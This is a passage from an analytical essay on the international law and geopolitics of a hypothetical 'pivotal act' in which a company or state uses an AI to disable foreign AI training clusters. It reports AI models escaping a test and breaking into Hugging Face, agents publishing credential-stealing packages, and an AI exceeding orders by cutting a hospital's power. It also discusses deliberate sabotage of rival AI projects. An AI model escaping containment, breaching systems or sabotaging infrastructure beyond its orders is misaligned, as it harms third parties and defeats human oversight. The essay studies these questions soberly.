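Version two meets none of these tests. The company is not an organ of A, though the official is. He has given the company no instructions and doesn't control the operation, and nobody in A's government has adopted the attack. This is step three on Healey's scale, which is not enough to attribute the attack to A.

An official's omission is conduct of the state, so State A is responsible for his failure to object to the plan, even though it isn't responsible for the attack. State A can't easily reply that only a deputy in the trade ministry knew, because an official's rank doesn't matter. It might argue that he heard the plan at a private dinner, or that stopping it wasn't part of his job.

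In one case, a government's silence did help make private conduct attributable to it. Just after Iran's revolution, Revolutionary Guards carried out immigration and customs checks at Tehran airport. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible for what they did there, partly because the new government must have known about it and did not specifically object. But the Guards were doing the government's work while its ordinary officials were absent. Article 9 covers only that unusual situation, so it does not apply to version two, where A's police and courts are working normally.

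Even one sentence from the official could change whether the attack counts as A's act. If he asks the company to wait until after a summit, he has begun to influence the operation but probably doesn't control it. If he tells the company to go ahead, B can argue that an organ of A authorized the attack, which would normally make it A's act.

B might never learn which of these he said. In May 1960 Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires and later flew him to Israel. When Argentina complained, Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied her government's involvement. The UN Security Council passed a resolution implying that Israel had at least known of the plan and consented to it. The International Law Commission suggests that a state's later adoption of an act can resolve doubts about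 who directed it. Israel put Eichmann on trial, but A could leave the broken machines in B and say nothing.

### What A owes even if the attack is not its own

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who laid the mines, but in 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without its knowledge and it had failed to warn the ships. The court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

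Lawyers call the standard *due diligence*, and it requires reasonable efforts but not success. In version one, A breaches it only if officials knew of the plan, or arguably should have known, and could have stopped it. In version two, A knew and could have stopped it, which gives B a strong claim. B might do better than Bosnia, which got no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide because it could not prove that a serious effort by Serbia would have averted the killings. If A is the United States, the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models would help B prove that a serious effort by A would have worked.

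Whether this duty covers computer networks is less certain. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law on cyber operations by experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre, concludes that it does. But in 2015 a UN group of government experts included the idea only as a voluntary norm, and Israel has publicly doubted that it binds states in cyberspace.

Recent incidents have made it harder for a government to claim that it could not have foreseen another. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. It also discusses a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Nothing public suggests that American officials knew of either in advance, so the United States probably broke no duty to prevent them.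 Knowing that AI agents sometimes escape is also different from knowing about a planned attack. Governments depend heavily on companies to report incidents, and OpenAI did not tell European regulators about one in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

Some governments claim a more drastic right, to use force in another country against private attackers if that country is unwilling or unable to stop them. The United States relied on this claim in 2014, when it bombed the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Mexico and Brazil, among others, have objected. Critics argue that the doctrine lets one government judge another's competence and then bomb its territory.

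If B accepts the doctrine, the official's silence could be dangerous for A. In version one, A can arrest the company's leaders to show that it is willing and able to act. If A does the same in version two, B can answer that A knew and did nothing. The silence doesn't make the attack A's act in law, but it gives B its best argument for striking the company's data centres inside A.

A might try to use the same doctrine first, on the ground that B won't control its own AI developers. But the doctrine applies to private groups that carry out or threaten armed attacks, and a company training a dangerous model has not attacked anyone. A claim of self-defence against an imminent danger would also be difficult. In 1837 British forces entered American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a private steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American government demanded proof of a necessity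 that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A project that has time to draft a finding and consult its lawyers has time to deliberate, so it would not meet that standard.

### Does it matter that an AI carried out the attack?

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) treats attribution as simple when one of a state's own organs fields an autonomous AI system, because Article 4 applies whatever carried out the individual action. Autonomy complicates the responsibility of individual people, but that is a separate matter. The legal scholar Jaemin Lee, whose argument Verfassungsblog (2024) quotes and disputes, thinks AI systems may eventually exceed human control, and that it would then be problematic to hold the owner responsible for actions it neither knew of nor controlled. Applying Article 4 seems right for version three. A state is still responsible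 for the acts of a soldier who disobeys orders, and it would be odd if it could escape responsibility by replacing him with software that it understood less well.

The argument doesn't help B in versions one and two, where the company deploys the AI. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes three separate findings about an AI's cyber operation: whose system carried it out, who deployed the system, and who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. B's investigators might recognise the company's AI from its code and servers, but in version two they would find no deployment record in A's government, because nobody there made one. In version three the record exists but is secret, so A could be legally responsible without B being able to prove it.

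A's responsibility is harder to determine if the AI does more than anyone ordered. Suppose it shuts down an electrical substation to stop a cluster in D, and a hospital loses power. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) from legal causation (whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). A plainly caused the blackout in the factual sense. To avoid responsibility, it would have to argue that nobody could have foreseen the blackout, which is a weak argument when large clusters and hospitals often draw on the same grid. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) examines the role of intention. If the ban on force covered only intended effects, A could deny having used force against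 the hospital.

As a remedy, *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could deploy AI agents designed to obey the treaties those states have agreed to, in a way that other countries could verify. An agent that followed the UN Charter might refuse the order in version three, but its designers would first have to decide whether disabling a cluster counts as a use of force.

### Is disabling a cluster a use of force?

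Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. B could therefore be the victim of unlawful force and still have no right to use force in return. The United States, however, claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. If A is the United States, B could cite that position against it.

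The Charter doesn't mention computers, so the Tallinn experts judged whether a cyber operation was a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional operation. They thought governments would consider how severe, immediate, direct, invasive and measurable the effects were. Governments would also consider whether the operation had a military character, how far a state was involved, and whether the law presumes that kind of act to be lawful. The Stuxnet worm wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and caused no known casualties. The experts regarded it as a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

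The method therefore matters in the test case. If the AI burns out the chips, the operation resembles Stuxnet on a much larger scale and is probably a use of force. B could plausibly call it an armed attack. If the AI only locks the owners out until they reinstall their software, it is less clear whether the operation is a use of force. France has said that a cyber operation can be a use of force without causing physical damage, and the Netherlands has not ruled this out where the economic harm is very serious. Many governments have taken no clear position.

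An operation that falls short of force can still be unlawful. States may not coerce each other on matters each is entitled to decide for itself, and switching off B's AI industry to stop B from pursuing its own AI policy fits that description well. B could also complain that the operation violated its sovereignty. Three weeks after its destroyers hit the mines, Britain swept the Corfu Channel without Albania's permission and argued that it needed the mines as evidence. The sweep removed a lethal hazard from an international waterway, but the ICJ held that it violated Albania's sovereignty. Britain now denies that a separate rule on sovereignty applies to cyber operations, so in B's position it would have to rely on the rule against coercion.

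Aggression is a graver charge. Article 3(g) of the UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression covers a state that sends armed bands or mercenaries to carry out serious acts of armed force against another state, or that is substantially involved in such acts. The ICJ accepted this as customary law in the Nicaragua case, though it held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support was not an armed attack. A company that runs software from its own offices doesn't much resemble an armed band, and one official's silence would hardly count as sending it. Article 3(b), which covers a state's use of any weapons against another's territory, fits version three better if a court accepts that the AI is a weapon. The Definition also rules out any political, economic or military justification for aggression, so it would not help A that its fears were sincere.

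The table applies these rules to the three versions.

| | Attributable to A? | Duty that A may have breached | What B and D may lawfully do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version one: company alone | No, unless A later adopts the attack | Due diligence, if A knew or should have known and could have stopped it | Prosecute or sue the company; protest; restrict trade where treaties allow it |
| Version two: one official stays silent | Not on silence alone; yes if he gave instructions or A later adopts the attack | Due diligence, because A knew and could have stopped it | All of the above; demand reparation from A; take countermeasures if A refuses |
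| Version three: joint project on a signed order | Yes | The ban on force if the AI wrecks hardware; otherwise probably the rules on coercion and sovereignty | All of the above; use force in self-defence if the operation was an armed attack |

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that pressures another state to stop a breach or repair it. It must be proportionate and can't involve force. In the first two versions, B could use force inside A only after an armed attack, and only if the "unwilling or unable" doctrine is good law. Self-defence must also be necessary, so B may not bomb A merely to punish an operation that ended in an afternoon. But A would have to keep disabling whatever B rebuilt, so B could reasonably argue that another attack was coming.

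D's position changes if it has joined a coalition project of the kind Forethought favours. If D validly agreed that its partners could disable its clusters, it would have no complaint as long as they kept to the agreement. D might also share responsibility for the attack on B, because the conduct of a joint organ of several states is attributable to each of them.

### Could A plead necessity?

A could admit that it breached a duty and argue that it had no choice. Article 25 allows this plea only if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and A must not have contributed substantially to the emergency.

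Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* is an encouraging precedent for A. In March 1967 this Liberian oil tanker ran aground outside British territorial waters and began to pollute the English coast. After other remedies had failed, the government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no country protested. But the ship was already a wreck and everybody could see the oil, whereas B's clusters are working normally and B denies that they are dangerous.

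A peril can be legally "imminent" even if it is distant. In 1989 Hungary suspended work on dams it was building with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, because it feared environmental damage. The ICJ rejected its plea of necessity in 1997 but accepted that a distant peril qualifies as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. In theory, someone who thinks B's project will inevitably kill everyone could meet that standard. Proving it would be difficult, because A must establish the peril objectively and can't be the only judge. Some scientific uncertainty is acceptable if the available evidence clearly establishes the danger, but experts still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction.

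In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the law professors Martin and Kelly apply the precautionary principle to AGI. They argue that when the possible harm is enormous, states should act to reduce it without waiting for scientific certainty. But they use the principle to support a treaty, and A would still have to prove the peril before disabling other countries' property.

Their proposal is also relevant to whether the attack was the only way. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it is slower or more expensive, and cooperation with other countries counts as an alternative. Martin and Kelly think a narrow, binding agreement on AGI is feasible and could begin with the few states that lead in AI. A would answer that a treaty takes years, while B will finish training its model in two weeks. B could ask whether A had tried to negotiate a treaty in earlier years.

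A's own conduct may also defeat the plea. The ICJ counted it against Hungary that it had helped to bring about the situation it complained of. If A is the United States, B would point to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Martin and Kelly describe as a call for a global AI arms race. B would add that A's company built an AI able to disable every large cluster in two countries, which gives a rival good reason to speed up its own AI development.

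A would have a better case if the operation were temporary. When Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas in 1893 to save the herd, it called the ban provisional and offered to negotiate a longer settlement with Britain. A could likewise lock B's clusters for a month and offer to unlock them under inspection.

If the AI destroys the chips instead, the plea of necessity probably isn't available. The International Law Commission (2001) explained that Article 25 is not meant to override the rules on the use of force, which contain their own exceptions. Necessity also doesn't excuse the breach of a peremptory norm (a rule so basic that states can't agree to set it aside), such as the ban on aggression. So the plea is most plausible for a brief, reversible operation, which would do the least to stop B from building a dangerous AI. Even if the plea succeeded, Article 27 leaves open whether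 A must compensate the owners in B and D for their losses.

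## Would other countries treat a state-backed intervention as national aggression?

Lawyers could argue for years about whether the operation in the test case meets the legal definition of aggression, but B's leaders would have hours or days to decide what had happened to their clusters and whom to punish. Two guesses about how they would react are plausible, and each supports a different choice of executor.

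At first glance, state backing seems to make things worse. If a company in country A disables the clusters, country B is the victim of an enormous crime and can demand arrests. If A's head of government ordered the operation, B has been attacked by a country with an army and perhaps nuclear weapons, and B's public will expect its leaders to retaliate against A.

The second guess is that B would find a lone company more frightening than a state. B's leaders have spent their careers threatening other governments, bargaining with them and protesting when they break their word. They have no such experience with a chief executive who can shut down B's AI industry and whose own government couldn't or wouldn't stop him.

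Both guesses could be right. B's leaders might fear the company more but retaliate harder against the state, because it has bases, ships and exports they already know how to hit.

### How a state project could provoke a war

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, rates the risk of war between great powers as "high" if the US government runs a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than human experts at every kind of mental work. It rates the risk as "mid" if private companies stay in charge with little regulation, and lists "less international provocation" among the advantages of that path.

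These ratings are the team's own judgement, and they concern who builds the AI, not who attacks with it. But version three is close to what the team thinks a successful national project could do, since a large enough lead would let the United States stop competing projects abroad. The team doesn't recommend the private path either. It thinks companies would probably lose control of their AI or let dangerous people misuse it, and that no government would leave them alone for long once their systems could help design new weapons of mass destruction.

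*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a state project might provoke an attack before it had attacked anyone. People who want an American crash programme say that superintelligence would give the first country to build it such a decisive military advantage that even the threat of nuclear retaliation would no longer deter it. If they are right, China and Russia should regard the programme as a threat to their survival and would have to act before the Americans finished. A rival might gamble that a limited attack on data centres and chip factories would lead only to a limited war.

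Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could escape this danger and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race and the programme would be unnecessary. They might not know how far the programme had got, but the electricity, chips and researchers would be hard to hide. Or they might think they were winning, but then the American lead would be too small to leave the time for caution it was supposed to provide. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

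In one of their examples of how governments weigh such risks, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, which could kill everyone, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government that considers being at a rival's mercy as bad as extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If B's leaders think the same way, they might accept a considerable risk of war after version three. They would care less about the lost clusters than about what A's AI could do to their missiles next.

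The best-known proposal in this area assumes that governments would sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. The superpower could covertly spoil a training run or physically destroy the machines. Knowing this, each side would be reluctant to make a bid for dominance.

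Version three doesn't fit ordinary MAIM, though A might hope to present it that way. MAIM is supposed to restrain everyone, but in the test case A disables the clusters in B and D while its own AI keeps running. Under MAIM, that makes A the country bidding for dominance, and others would be expected to sabotage A.

Critics doubt that the threats would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the basic threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that each country would have to see how close the other was to superintelligence, which is harder than the proposal acknowledges. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that any such regime assumes there is some level of AI progress that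 outsiders can detect and stop in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also rates the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high, and adds that the two countries might have to monitor each other so closely that the arrangement would start to resemble a treaty.

In the test case, A can disable B's clusters, a power that the RAND essay doubts, but B can't do the same to A. B would have to retaliate by other means, such as missiles, ordinary hacking or a ban on exporting minerals that A's chip factories need.

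In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks AGI is unlikely to give any country high confidence that it could destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike. The rival can use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its systems from any network, and the attacker can't rehearse the operation in the real world. The rival could even smuggle bombs into the attacker's ports. If Fearon is right, version three wouldn't threaten B's survival, and B's leaders would have less reason to panic. But they would still have nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects a nuclear power to answer coercion over something important by raising the risk of nuclear war.

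Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. He advises the country that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival is already nervous. Disabling every large cluster in two countries would give B's leaders a strong reason to believe in that potential. They would also interpret the operation in light of older disputes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. An operation like version three in the middle of such a crisis would look like the start of that war.

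### Would a lone company be more frightening?

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into protection, threats and reassurance. B can protect its clusters the same way whoever the attacker is. Threats and reassurance are harder to use when the attacker is a company.

B would find it hard to threaten the company alone, because the company's offices and data centres are in A, and bombing them would start a war with a country that may have had nothing to do with the plan. Mueller also points out that a threat is unlikely to deter someone who expects to stay hidden, though attacks small enough to hide tend to achieve less. The operation in the test case would be too large to overlook, but B might not know at first what had caused it. Fearon describes this problem in military systems, whose owners may be unable to tell an enemy's hack from an ordinary fault when something fails.

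Reassuring another country takes a promise it can believe. Mueller thinks such promises work best when the benefits continue only as long as everyone behaves well. A government can offer the other country trade, inspections or shared technology, and withdraw them later. A company has less to offer, and its next chief executive might not feel bound by the last one's promises.

Sarah Kreps's chapter suggests another reason for B to fear the company. She believes the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster, more open race could be safer. (Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem, because it makes companies and countries cut corners.) An unexplained private attack would leave B's leaders deeply uncertain about who was responsible, what the attacker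 wanted and whether more attacks were coming.

Katzke and Futerman's model of the race helps show how a lone company would affect trust between governments. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. With their illustrative numbers, each state's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
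|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose one state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than 1/9, so a little trust is enough. But this threshold depends on how bad winning the race would be. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

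The model has only two players, both governments. A company that can act by itself is a third player that neither government controls. B's leaders might believe everything A's government said and still expect the company to race or to attack them. A's promises would not help unless A first took control of the company. Version three damages trust more directly, because the government that broke that trust would also have to make the next promise.

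However, if a company is acting alone, B can ask A's government to take it over, which Forethought expects a government would do. B doesn't have that option when the state itself is acting. So a lone company is most frightening if A's government has lost control of it, and much less so if the government is already moving to stop it.

B's leaders might also refuse to believe that the company acted alone. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the more American companies talk about the military importance of their AI, the more reason China has to treat them as part of a national-security project. It cites June 2026 reports suggesting that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American government's electronic spying agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It calls the American trend "soft nationalization",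 in which companies stay private but share information with the government, work on classified projects and give it priority in a crisis.

China has its own version, which the article calls "state steering". Beijing can influence an AI company without owning it, through party channels, government contracts and access to chips. Officials used to that system might find it hard to imagine an American company planning something so large without the White House knowing. American officials would probably be just as sceptical if the company were Chinese.

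Mueller mentions the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington could control an AGI built by an American company. He gives this as one reason they might not bother to attack American AI projects. In version one, the same doubt would be less reassuring, because the company would already have attacked China, or whichever country is B.

### How countries have reacted to attacks by states

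No one has ever carried out a pivotal act. The real cases below involved a reactor, a ship, a company's servers or access to a product, and none was an attempt to stop the whole world from building AI. They are evidence only about how governments treat different kinds of attacker.

Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor is the closest precedent in motive. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would help Iraq make nuclear weapons. The raid killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which "strongly condemns" the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and says Iraq is entitled to redress. In November the General Assembly went further and called the raid an "act of aggression", over American and Israeli opposition.

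Almost every government treated Israel's raid on Iraq as the act of a nation, and many called it aggression. But the Security Council imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution condemning the raid and delayed delivery of some fighter jets Israel had ordered by about two months. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back at the time.

Iraq's more important response was to pursue nuclear weapons more seriously. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded from Iraqi sources that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme after years in which Iraq's nuclear efforts had drifted. This is worrying for AI because clusters are easier to replace than a reactor and B would know what to hide. Frelinger and Mueller, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), recommend that the United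 States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. If B and D did the same after version three, A's next operation would be much harder.

Israel handled a similar raid differently in September 2007. It destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria and did not officially acknowledge doing so for more than ten years. Israeli officials had reportedly calculated that if they didn't boast, Bashar al-Assad could pretend that nothing much had happened. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate.

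An attacker that hides its part in an operation therefore gives the victim's leaders a way to avoid a war, at least when only a few people know what the victim lost. The loss would be hard to keep secret in the test case, because the clusters in B and D belong to companies whose staff and customers would notice at once that their AI had stopped working.

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, used a method closer to that of the test case. Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel for the worm, but Iran did not claim to have suffered an armed attack or start a war. Starting in late 2011, hackers working for private companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic. A leaked NSA document described those attacks as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear programme. By that account, Iran responded to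 a state's sabotage by hurting private firms in that state.

Much heavier attacks on Iran followed. On 12 June 2025 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found that Iran was breaking its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, bombing nuclear sites and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed three of the sites. The next day Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire began on 24 June, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

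Other governments reacted largely according to what they thought of Iran and the United States. China and Russia condemned the American bombing. Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and repeated that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had already said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. The Security Council had condemned Israel unanimously in 1981, but this time it passed no resolution, and the United States could have vetoed one.

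In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much wider war that killed its supreme leader. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. For some months, the earlier American strikes had looked like evidence that a powerful country can disable a dangerous programme with few serious consequences.

These targets all belonged to governments that the attacker regarded as enemies. The *Rainbow Warrior* is a better case for country D, the ally. In July 1985 French agents blew up this ship in a New Zealand harbour to stop the environmental group Greenpeace from protesting against French nuclear tests, and a photographer drowned. New Zealand's police treated the bombing as a crime and arrested two of the agents within days. France denied involvement until September, when its prime minister admitted that the agents had acted on orders.

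The admission turned a murder investigation into a dispute between two friendly governments. New Zealand did not threaten France with force, and France put pressure on New Zealand's exports. In 1986 the UN Secretary-General arranged a settlement in which France apologised, paid $7 million and promised to keep the two agents on a remote Pacific island for three years. France brought both home early, and arbitrators later ruled that it had broken the agreement.

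The case only partly supports the second guess. Because France was a state, New Zealand could negotiate with it, and got an apology and some money. But France didn't keep the part of the bargain it found inconvenient, and New Zealand could do little about that.

### Whom victims blame when a company is involved

Hugging Face did not know at first who had broken into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab, "given the sophistication of the agent", and had been right, but he did not name a country. David Wroe and Justin Bassi of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute wrote in Open Forum's *Running amok* that the suspected lab was "presumably Chinese". The culprit was OpenAI, which is an American company, like Hugging Face.

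Two security experts had suggested that a foreign rival was responsible, though the victim hadn't mentioned one. In version one, the first people to comment on the attack might suggest that A was behind it. The suspicion would matter most in the first few days, when B's leaders have to decide whether to put their forces on alert. OpenAI identified its own models as the likely attackers within days of Hugging Face's announcement, but a company that had attacked on purpose would take longer to admit it.

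Once people knew who was responsible, they mostly argued about the company. Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) collected comments from Australian academics. Vanessa Teague, a cryptographer, complained that OpenAI's announcement contained no apology or offer to pay for the damage. Jacqueline Boaks, a philosopher, objected that OpenAI played down its own control over the system by describing an attack "driven, end to end" by an autonomous agent. Michael Noetel, a psychologist, praised the company for disclosing the incident but thought the law should require such disclosure.

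Some of them still saw a national problem. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI governance, connected the incident to the Australian prime minister's warning a few days earlier that the country could not outsource its sovereignty to foreign technology companies. Dominic Meagher, of the Australian National University, wanted investment in Australian AI so that the country would not have to accept decisions made in the United States or China. Both were worried about depending on companies that Australia doesn't control, but neither accused Washington of an attack.

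An OpenAI agent also breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. A government in Australia's position can hold OpenAI responsible and still ask Washington for stricter rules on how the company tests its models. Such a request would treat the United States as the company's regulator rather than as an aggressor.

But these were accidents, and B would find it harder to be so calm about a company that disabled its AI industry on purpose. NSO Group is a more useful comparison, because the Israeli company sold its Pegasus software for spying and Israel's defence ministry licensed the exports. In July 2021 journalists reported that a phone number used by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, was on a list of possible targets chosen by NSO's customers. Macron telephoned the Israeli prime minister about the report, though NSO denied that he had been a target.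 In November the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist, but said it was not taking action against the governments of the countries where the blacklisted companies were based.

France complained to Israel, and the United States punished the company even though Israel had approved the sales. Both countries were on good terms with Israel, which presumably softened their responses. D might respond to version two in the same way, by sanctioning the company and complaining to A's head of government, but B has less reason to show such restraint.

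Russia's response to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, suggests how a rival might behave. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since 2022. In October 2022, a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that such "quasi-civilian" satellites might be a legitimate target for retaliation. Russia was treating private equipment as part of the Western war effort, much as Kaiser Wilhelm, in his telegram to Kruger, treated the Jameson Raid as a British act after Britain had disowned it.

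### How allies reacted to the June 2026 directive

The June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two newest models is a rare example of a government turning a company's AI into an instrument of national policy overnight. It affected friendly countries too, though it restricted a product and involved no force.

The Commerce Department issued the order under its power to control exports. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. At a G7 summit soon afterwards, the leaders of Canada and France raised concerns about depending on American AI companies that Washington could cut off without warning. Two Canadian companies, Cohere and Bell, then announced a partnership to run "sovereign" AI entirely from data centres in Canada.

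Although Anthropic had switched the models off for everybody, Canada and France directed their complaint mainly at the US government. In this case, the government's involvement led its allies to see a company's decision as a national one. They responded by trying to depend less on the United States, but nobody called the decision aggression.

They also had an alternative in GLM 5.2, a model the Chinese company Zhipu released the day after the order. Researchers later found that it could match Mythos at finding software bugs, according to the same account. The Cairo Review warns that every such intervention makes freely available models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to foreigners who don't want to rely on Washington's goodwill. When Hugging Face investigated its breach in July, the safety filters on some leading commercial models blocked its requests because the material looked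 malicious, so its staff used GLM 5.2 instead.

If an ally looks for alternatives after losing access to two models for a few weeks, D would surely do more after losing its largest clusters. Even if it didn't retaliate with force, it could expel A's companies, share less intelligence or buy its next chips from B. Any of these would weaken the alliance A would need in a confrontation with B.

### Trust, Chinese warnings and a telephone line

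A state-backed intervention by the United States would begin with limited goodwill. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median shares were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

The survey suggests that the choice of state matters. An operation backed by the European Union might meet less suspicion than the same operation backed by Washington or Beijing, although the EU is less likely to carry one out because the leading AI companies are American and Chinese. However, the survey covered regulation, which is much milder than sabotage, and it didn't measure whether people would trust an American company more than the American government.

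China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development, including through "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase aimed at American controls on exporting chips to China. If Beijing already describes a refusal to sell chips as coercion, it is unlikely to describe destroying them more mildly. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists also stress what they call asymmetric strategic stability, meaning that each power must remain vulnerable to the other. An American AI that could disable Chinese computers at will would threaten that balance even if its operators used it only against training clusters.

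China has responded with more restraint to ordinary hacking. In April 2025, police in Harbin accused three people they described as NSA agents of attacking computer systems during the Asian Winter Games, and put them on a wanted list. They also claimed that two American universities had taken part. The Chinese authorities thus treated an operation they attributed to the American state as a crime. American prosecutors have charged Chinese military hackers in much the same way since 2014. A government can evidently blame another state for an attack without treating it as an act of war, provided the damage is small enough to tolerate.

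In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced regular talks with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. These give the two governments a better way to discuss such incidents. The United States called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

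A channel of this kind favours the second guess, since it connects governments, not companies. But its usefulness depends on what A has to say. In version three, a call from A's head of government would confirm that A had attacked, and he could at best explain why and promise to go no further. In version two, A's officials would have to decide whether to mention their conversation with the company. In version one, they could truthfully say that the company had acted without their knowledge, but B's leaders would have little reason to believe this over the telephone. They would probably want the company's leaders arrested, its AI switched off, and their own experts sent to check.

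## Can one government authorize an act that binds the rest of the world?

Suppose version three of the test case goes as well as it could. The president's lawyers approve the finding, eight members of Congress hear about the operation beforehand, and B decides not to retaliate. The owners in B and D can still ask what gave A's government the right to decide this for them. Their complaint is a moral one, and it comes from a short argument:

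1. Disabling the clusters imposes a decision on people outside A.
2. Nobody may impose a decision like that on people without having authority over them.
3. A government gets its authority from the people it governs, and A doesn't govern anyone in B or D.
4. So the approval of A's government doesn't give anyone the right to disable the clusters.

Something other than A's approval might still justify the operation, such as a right of self-defence. But the company in version one could claim the same right without asking anyone. This is a problem for people who want the government to give the order because they think an order would make the operation morally legitimate. A's government has no authority over people in B and D, so it can't authorize the operation if such authority is required, and if it isn't required, the company didn't need the government's permission.

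### Does the operation decide for everyone?

Governments affect foreigners all the time. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers in Brazil often pay more, and few people think it should ask Brazil first. Someone could argue that the operation affects most of the world in the same way, since A disables machines in two countries and a farmer in Kenya loses nothing.

But Brazil can respond to American interest rates by changing its own policies. B can't respond by building a new cluster, because A will disable that one too, and A would do the same to Kenya if it ever tried to train a large model. A pivotal act is meant to take this option away from everybody. If it worked, it would set AI policy for countries that A never touched, leave A with the most powerful AI in the world, and expose everyone to any war that followed. The owners in B and D have the strongest complaint,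 but the act would affect everyone to some degree.

### Who may use force?

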